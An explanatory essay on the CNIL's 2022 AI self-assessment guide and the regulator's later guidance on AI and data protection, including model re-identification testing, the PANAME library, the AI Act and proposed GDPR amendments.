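The CNIL found a comparable problem when it inspected an organisation that used software to assess job candidates' social skills from video CVs. According to the CNIL, the software could not cope with the diversity of candidates' accents, which produced a discriminatory bias. Such software might do well on average if most of the test videos featured familiar accents. Answering the guide's questions about representative data and realistic tests might have exposed the problem before the organisation used the software on any candidate.

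Other tools fail on the more basic question of whether they are needed. The CNIL describes software that films a candidate answering questions, analyses tiny facial expressions, and gives scores such as 83% for rigour and 48% for agreeableness. It advises recruiters against using such a tool because no serious research seems to support the results, a problem that would remain even if men and women received equal scores.

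Another example in the guide is a company hiring its first employee, a scaffolder. The company receives ten applications, ranks them with an off-the-shelf tool, and hires the top candidate without comparing that person with the others. The seller has not explained how the tool works, the company has not told the applicants about the automated decision, and it hardly needs software to review ten applications. The company could have discovered all three problems by answering the guide's questions honestly.

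### Questions without thresholds

Open questions suit a guide that covers systems as different as a spam filter and an industrial robot. A fixed error limit would make little sense for both, and a provider might design its tests just to stay below it. Open questions also let the CNIL ask about a new technique, such as federated learning, before there is agreement on how well it should work.

But most of the questions don't indicate what an adequate answer would be. The CNIL asks whether an organisation considers the quality of its system's output "sufficient", and the employer in the example could look at the 85% and honestly answer yes. The format also makes every question look equally important, although an organisation without a legal basis is breaking the law and one that keeps its code private may be doing nothing wrong. Large organisations with a data protection officer can tell the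 difference, but a small firm buying its first AI tool may well not be able to.

The best reply to this criticism comes from the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which a controller must comply with the rules and be able to show that it does. The controller knows its system, its purpose and the people affected, so it should decide what is good enough and defend that decision. The CNIL applies this reasoning to recruiters who use video tools, requiring them to be able to justify the need for them. The employer would therefore have to explain why it accepted missing 25% of suitable women, and what it did when it found out, rather than just write "yes" beside the question about quality.

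Accountability explains why the CNIL leaves the decision to the controller, but not why the guide offers so little help in making it. The 2023 recruitment guide shows that the CNIL could have offered more help without setting numerical limits. Its examples of the scaffolder and the executive assistant give readers a fairly good idea of what is acceptable, and one such pair on each fact sheet would have made the self-assessment guide much easier to use.

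### Tools from other organisations

For a more detailed evaluation, the CNIL directs readers to the last part of the guide, *AI systems compliance* (2022), which lists 33 publications and tools from other organisations. The publications include guidance from the British, Spanish and Norwegian data protection authorities and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The assessment tools include the Canadian government's algorithmic impact assessment and a checklist from the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI.

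The list also includes software for developers. LIME and SHAP help explain which features of an application raised or lowered its ranking, and Microsoft's Fairlearn can compare error rates between groups, as the employer in the example needs to do. The CNIL warns that it did not help write any of the listed references and that using them does not guarantee compliance.

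## How the guide was received and what followed it, 2022 to 2026

Lawyers and compliance advisers welcomed the guide as a practical tool. Sixtine Crouzet, an associate at Fieldfisher in Belgium, reviewed the 2022 package while the European Parliament was still working on the AI Act. Crouzet wrote that the CNIL's earlier work on AI had mostly identified problems, such as unintelligible algorithms and discriminatory decisions, whereas the guide offered detailed checklists that organisations could use immediately. EU-level guidance barely covered AI at the time, so Crouzet considered the French documents valuable outside France too.

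Crouzet also suggested that companies could use the fact sheets to find questions for prospective AI suppliers. The guide could help with writing a DPIA too, since some of its questions cover the same information. Because the checklists are technical, Crouzet recommended involving at least the data protection officer, the IT and security teams, and the people who run the system, though a small firm may have no data protection officer or IT and security teams.

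In *CNIL guidelines on the data protection-compliant use of AI*, Thadchanamoorthy advised companies to consult specialists after completing the guide, because the CNIL had deliberately kept it general. The article's publisher, activeMind, sells such advice, but the recommendation is reasonable because the guide sets no thresholds.

It is hard to tell how many organisations have used the guide, because they answer its questions in private. The key figures in the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) include 10.5 million visits to its websites and 1,351 requests for advice, but no separate count for the guide.

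Crouzet also read the package as the CNIL's bid to become France's AI supervisor. The 2021 proposal left each member state to choose its own authorities, and the EU's data protection authorities had already argued that they should have the job. The CNIL has since obtained much of what Crouzet thought it wanted. In 2025 the government gave it four roles, subject to confirmation by Parliament. It will keep its existing role under data protection law, check that nobody uses prohibited AI systems, warn when systems threaten fundamental rights, and supervise the market for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment and biometrics. Denis, its chair, sees this as recognition of the CNIL's expertise and of its work since 2023, which does not include the 2022 guide.

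### From one guide to a series of recommendations

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the CNIL's priorities. In 2023 the CNIL created an AI department, partly to prepare for the AI Act. In May of that year it published an action plan, which it presented as a response to generative AI "such as ChatGPT". The plan also covered enforcement, and CNIL slides from 2024 list audit methods and tools for inspectors among the plan's aims. The AI department still had only six people by the time of the 2025 annual report.

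On 11 October 2023 the CNIL published draft how-to sheets on building training datasets and asked for comments. The consultation was due to close on 16 November, according to OpenDataFrance's *La CNIL ouvre une consultation sur la constitution de bases de données*, but ran until 15 December. The CNIL received 43 contributions, including 18 from private companies and three from trade unions, according to its summary of the responses, *Public consultation* (2024). It released the final sheets in April 2024. In a webinar that month, the CNIL (2024) said it had clarified their scope, their relationship to the AI Act and the rules on collecting data from websites.

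The CNIL counts eight sheets in this first series, but the lawyers Wucher-North and Batiste (2023), in *French data protection agency CNIL issues first AI guidance*, counted nine. They probably included the annex, which a chart in the CNIL's summary lists alongside an introductory sheet numbered 0 and sheets 1 to 7.

The CNIL opened a second consultation on 10 June 2024, which included a questionnaire on whether the GDPR applies to AI models themselves (CNIL, *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA*, 2025). The resulting recommendations came out in stages. On 7 February 2025, the CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) announced recommendations on informing people and respecting their rights. On 22 July, the CNIL (2025) added the last three, on labelling training data, securing development and deciding whether a model falls under the GDPR. By then it had also covered legitimate interest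 and web scraping.

The July release included a checklist for developers, the CNIL's *Développement des systèmes d’IA* (2025). The CNIL's English version, *Development of AI Systems* (2026), has the same content and followed in January 2026, about half a year later. This was a slightly longer delay than for the 2022 guide.

These texts repeat much of the CNIL's 2022 reasoning. The CNIL still separates development from use, accepts large training datasets if the developer can justify them, and recommends a trial with fictitious data. In April 2025 it listed the 2022 compliance page, the how-to sheets and the guide on one page, titled *IA : les grands principes pour se mettre en conformité*.

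This shows continuity, but not that the guide shaped the later work, since both apply the same law and would resemble each other anyway. Denis dates the CNIL's guidance effort to 2023, and Bouguettaya's *France*, a lawyer's article on the July 2025 sheets, also dates the start of the CNIL's series of AI documents to 2023. The action plan and the consultations influenced the later work more directly, because the CNIL itself explains what it changed as a result.

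### What the later texts do differently

The how-to sheets and the checklist cover only development, which the 2022 guide calls the learning phase. The guide also covers the system's use. An employer that buys a finished tool to rank job applications will therefore find much less guidance in the later texts than the company that built the tool will.

Several contributors to the first consultation questioned this division, because many organisations now adapt an existing model instead of building their own. The CNIL kept the division and classed fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, as development. Fine-tuning requires design choices, a dataset and training, just as building a model from scratch does. An insurer that fine-tunes a language model on its customers' letters therefore has the same obligations as other developers, even though another company did most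 of the training.

The CNIL had only invited comments on the guide by email. The formal consultations led to visible changes. For example, contributors objected that developers who deleted their training data could not later check a system for bias. The CNIL amended the sheet so that developers may sort the data and keep what they need for audits, with restricted access and encryption. It did not allow them to keep data just because a dispute might arise.

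Contributors also asked whether the sheets were binding. In response, the CNIL distinguished more clearly between legal obligations, recommendations for meeting them, and good practices that go beyond what the law requires. An organisation may depart from a recommendation if it can justify its choice. The 2022 guide did not sort its questions into these categories.

#### Web scraping and general-purpose models

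Web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites, supplies much of the training data for large models. In 2022 the CNIL discussed the collection of online content using the tax authority's experiment as an example. In its 2026 summary, it sets out separate rules for private developers. The GDPR does not prohibit scraping as such, and developers may rely on their legitimate interests if they add safeguards. They must decide in advance what data they need, filter out the rest, and avoid sites whose owners refuse automated copying, for instance through a CAPTCHA test.

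Developers told the CNIL that they often could not guarantee that a scraped dataset was free of sensitive data, such as a remark about someone's health on a forum. The CNIL accepted that collecting a small amount by accident does not make the processing illegal, provided the developer took measures to exclude it. Once developers know about such data, they must delete it as far as possible. This rule is fairly generous, because a developer who seldom checks the dataset will find little to delete.

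General-purpose models also made it harder to define a purpose, because a large language model has no single use, unlike a model that detects tumours. The CNIL requires the developer of a general-purpose model to name the type of system and the capabilities that are technically feasible. According to Wucher-North and Batiste, the CNIL considers "development of a generative AI model" too vague. Some contributors found these criteria too loose to limit data collection, and others thought that nobody could predict a model's uses so early. The first group seems to have the better argument, because a developer who lists summarising, translating and answering questions as capabilities excludes very little text from collection.

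#### Measures instead of questions

The CNIL mostly uses the guide to ask whether an organisation has considered a problem, and the checklist to tell developers what to do. The difference is clearest for erasure. In 2022 the CNIL concluded that an organisation did not necessarily have to correct a model after erasing someone's training data. Now the developer must in principle retrain the model if the GDPR applies to it and the developer still has the training data. Developers can handle several requests in one round of retraining and may take up to three months. They must also give users the updated model, and the CNIL suggests contracts that require users to switch to it.

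Developers who can show that retraining would be disproportionate may filter the system's outputs instead. The CNIL prefers a general rule, such as blocking all private telephone numbers, to a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist would protect only those people, and the developer would have to keep a record of everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

### From asking about a model to attacking it

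The CNIL asked on the guide's security sheet whether a model's parameters count as personal data. In 2022 an organisation could answer no without testing anything, because the CNIL treated models as containing no personal data by default. The CNIL tells developers on the checklist to establish whether they need to run re-identification attacks on their own model, how thorough these should be, and how likely it is that someone could extract each type of data. Developers must also repeat the assessment regularly.

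The CNIL gives several signs that an attack test is necessary. The training data may be precise, rare or duplicated, or the model may have many parameters relative to the amount of training data. The model may also generate content similar to its training data, or attacks on similar models may have succeeded. The insurer's language model would show several of these signs.

If the model turns out to contain personal data, the developer can either apply the GDPR to it or try to make the data hard to extract. For example, the insurer could prevent anyone from downloading the model and filter its answers. It would then have to test the whole system by attacking it, and could treat the system's use as outside the GDPR only if the likelihood of re-identifying someone was "insignificant". The CNIL tells developers which test to run but doesn't say how small a likelihood is insignificant, so they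 have to decide that themselves.

#### How the CNIL's position changed

The CNIL had begun to shift its position before the European Data Protection Board acted. In its February 2024 response to the consultation, it said that storing or distributing a fine-tuned model that has memorised personal data counts as processing personal data, though it still treated this as a particular case.

In December 2024 the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. According to the CNIL, the Board concluded that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. To treat such a model as anonymous, a developer must very often show that it resists attempts to extract the data. The CNIL's July 2025 recommendation explains how to carry out and document this analysis, and its 2026 summary says that the GDPR covers these models "in most cases".

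The developer therefore has to show that a model is anonymous instead of assuming it. This requirement also removes most of the contradiction in the 2022 position on successful attacks, because a developer who follows the new recommendation should discover the weakness before an attacker does.

However, testing the model does not replace ordinary security. The CNIL thinks the most likely risks lie in other parts of a system, such as backups and interfaces. An attacker may find it easier to reach the training data through a software flaw than to carry out membership inference.

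#### What PANAME adds

Few developers have the expertise to attack their own models. Researchers have published many methods, but according to the CNIL's 2026 call for volunteers to test the PANAME software, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)*, the literature is scattered, the code is often unsuitable for industrial use, and there is no common standard. Small companies find it particularly hard to choose a suitable test.

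PANAME should make this easier. The CNIL launched the 18-month project in June 2025 with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital regulation experts at PEReN, and a privacy research project led by the computer science institute Inria. They are building a software library, at least partly open source, to let developers run some of these tests cheaply and uniformly. The CNIL asked volunteers which attacks, such as membership inference and model inversion, they wanted to try, and whether they could supply the shadow models that some attacks require.

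The tests themselves raise a data protection problem, because a successful test may extract personal data. The CNIL considers that the trial can count as scientific research. Participants still need a legal basis and a secure environment, and they must not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

The partners held a workshop to start the trial in April 2026 and planned to publish the library in the autumn. The CNIL's English news page on AI shows no announcement of the library's release between late May and 3 December. A good test result will show only that a model resists the attacks in the library, so developers will have to test again as researchers find new ones.

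### Guidance for organisations that use AI

In April 2026 the CNIL's English site still offered all seven fact sheets from the 2022 guide, including those on production and people's rights. The how-to sheets cover only the stages before a system goes into use, so the 2022 documents still seem to be the CNIL's broadest guidance on the production phase.

The CNIL's more recent guidance on using AI tends to address particular groups. By August 2026 its French compliance page, *IA*, included four sheets for small businesses on generative AI, separate answers for teachers and for those responsible for data in schools, and material on developing and evaluating AI in health care. The CNIL said in July 2025 that it had begun work with employers, unions and software developers on a framework for AI in the workplace. Its programme for 2026 covers AI models, health data and security, according to Digital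 Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

In a 2025 study that the CNIL carried out with the labour ministry and an association of data protection officers, 60% of these officers said they were often involved in AI projects. They also reported a strong need for support and for technical and legal training.

### How the final AI Act compares with the guide

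The EU adopted the AI Act in summer 2024, and it has applied in stages since 2 February 2025. The definition of a provider in the CNIL's 2026 account of the Act is almost word for word the one in the guide. The organisation that the guide calls a "user" is now usually called a "deployer". The new word is clearer, because most people would take the "user" of a recruitment tool to be a person, perhaps even the applicant. The CNIL warned readers of the guide against this confusion.

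The final Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of their training content. The guide has no role specific to these providers.

Neither set of labels determines who the data controller is, but the CNIL now explains this more fully than it did in the guide. If a customer decides both the purpose of a system and the techniques for building it, the customer is the controller and the developer is its processor. If the customer only sets a goal and leaves the design to the developer, the developer is the controller.

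Crouzet predicted that the guide would partly overlap with the Act's conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. Both cover data quality, logs, human oversight and security, so a provider that has answered the guide's questions should have some of the evidence ready. But the Act's requirements also apply where no personal data is involved, and the CNIL expressly excluded the Act's requirements from its later checklist.

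Providers have not yet had to test this prediction. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June 2026.

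### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's own rules on AI have not changed yet. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the text could still change before the institutions agree on it.

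The member states want the GDPR to say explicitly that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Organisations would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and people could object whatever the legal basis. The change would make little difference to the CNIL's advice on development, since the CNIL already accepts legitimate interest, but it would give that advice a firmer legal foundation.

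A change to the definition of personal data could have had larger effects, because the status of a model depends on it. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition but the member states refused. They did propose that pseudonymised data, in which direct identifiers have been removed or replaced, should not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. A developer who bought such data for training might then escape duties that the CNIL's recommendations now impose.

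The member states would also relax the rules on data breaches. An organisation must currently notify its data protection authority within 72 hours unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the proposal, it would have 96 hours and would have to report only breaches likely to create a high risk. It would probably still have to report a membership inference attack that revealed who had Alzheimer's disease, but might no longer have to report one that revealed who had used a film recommendation service.
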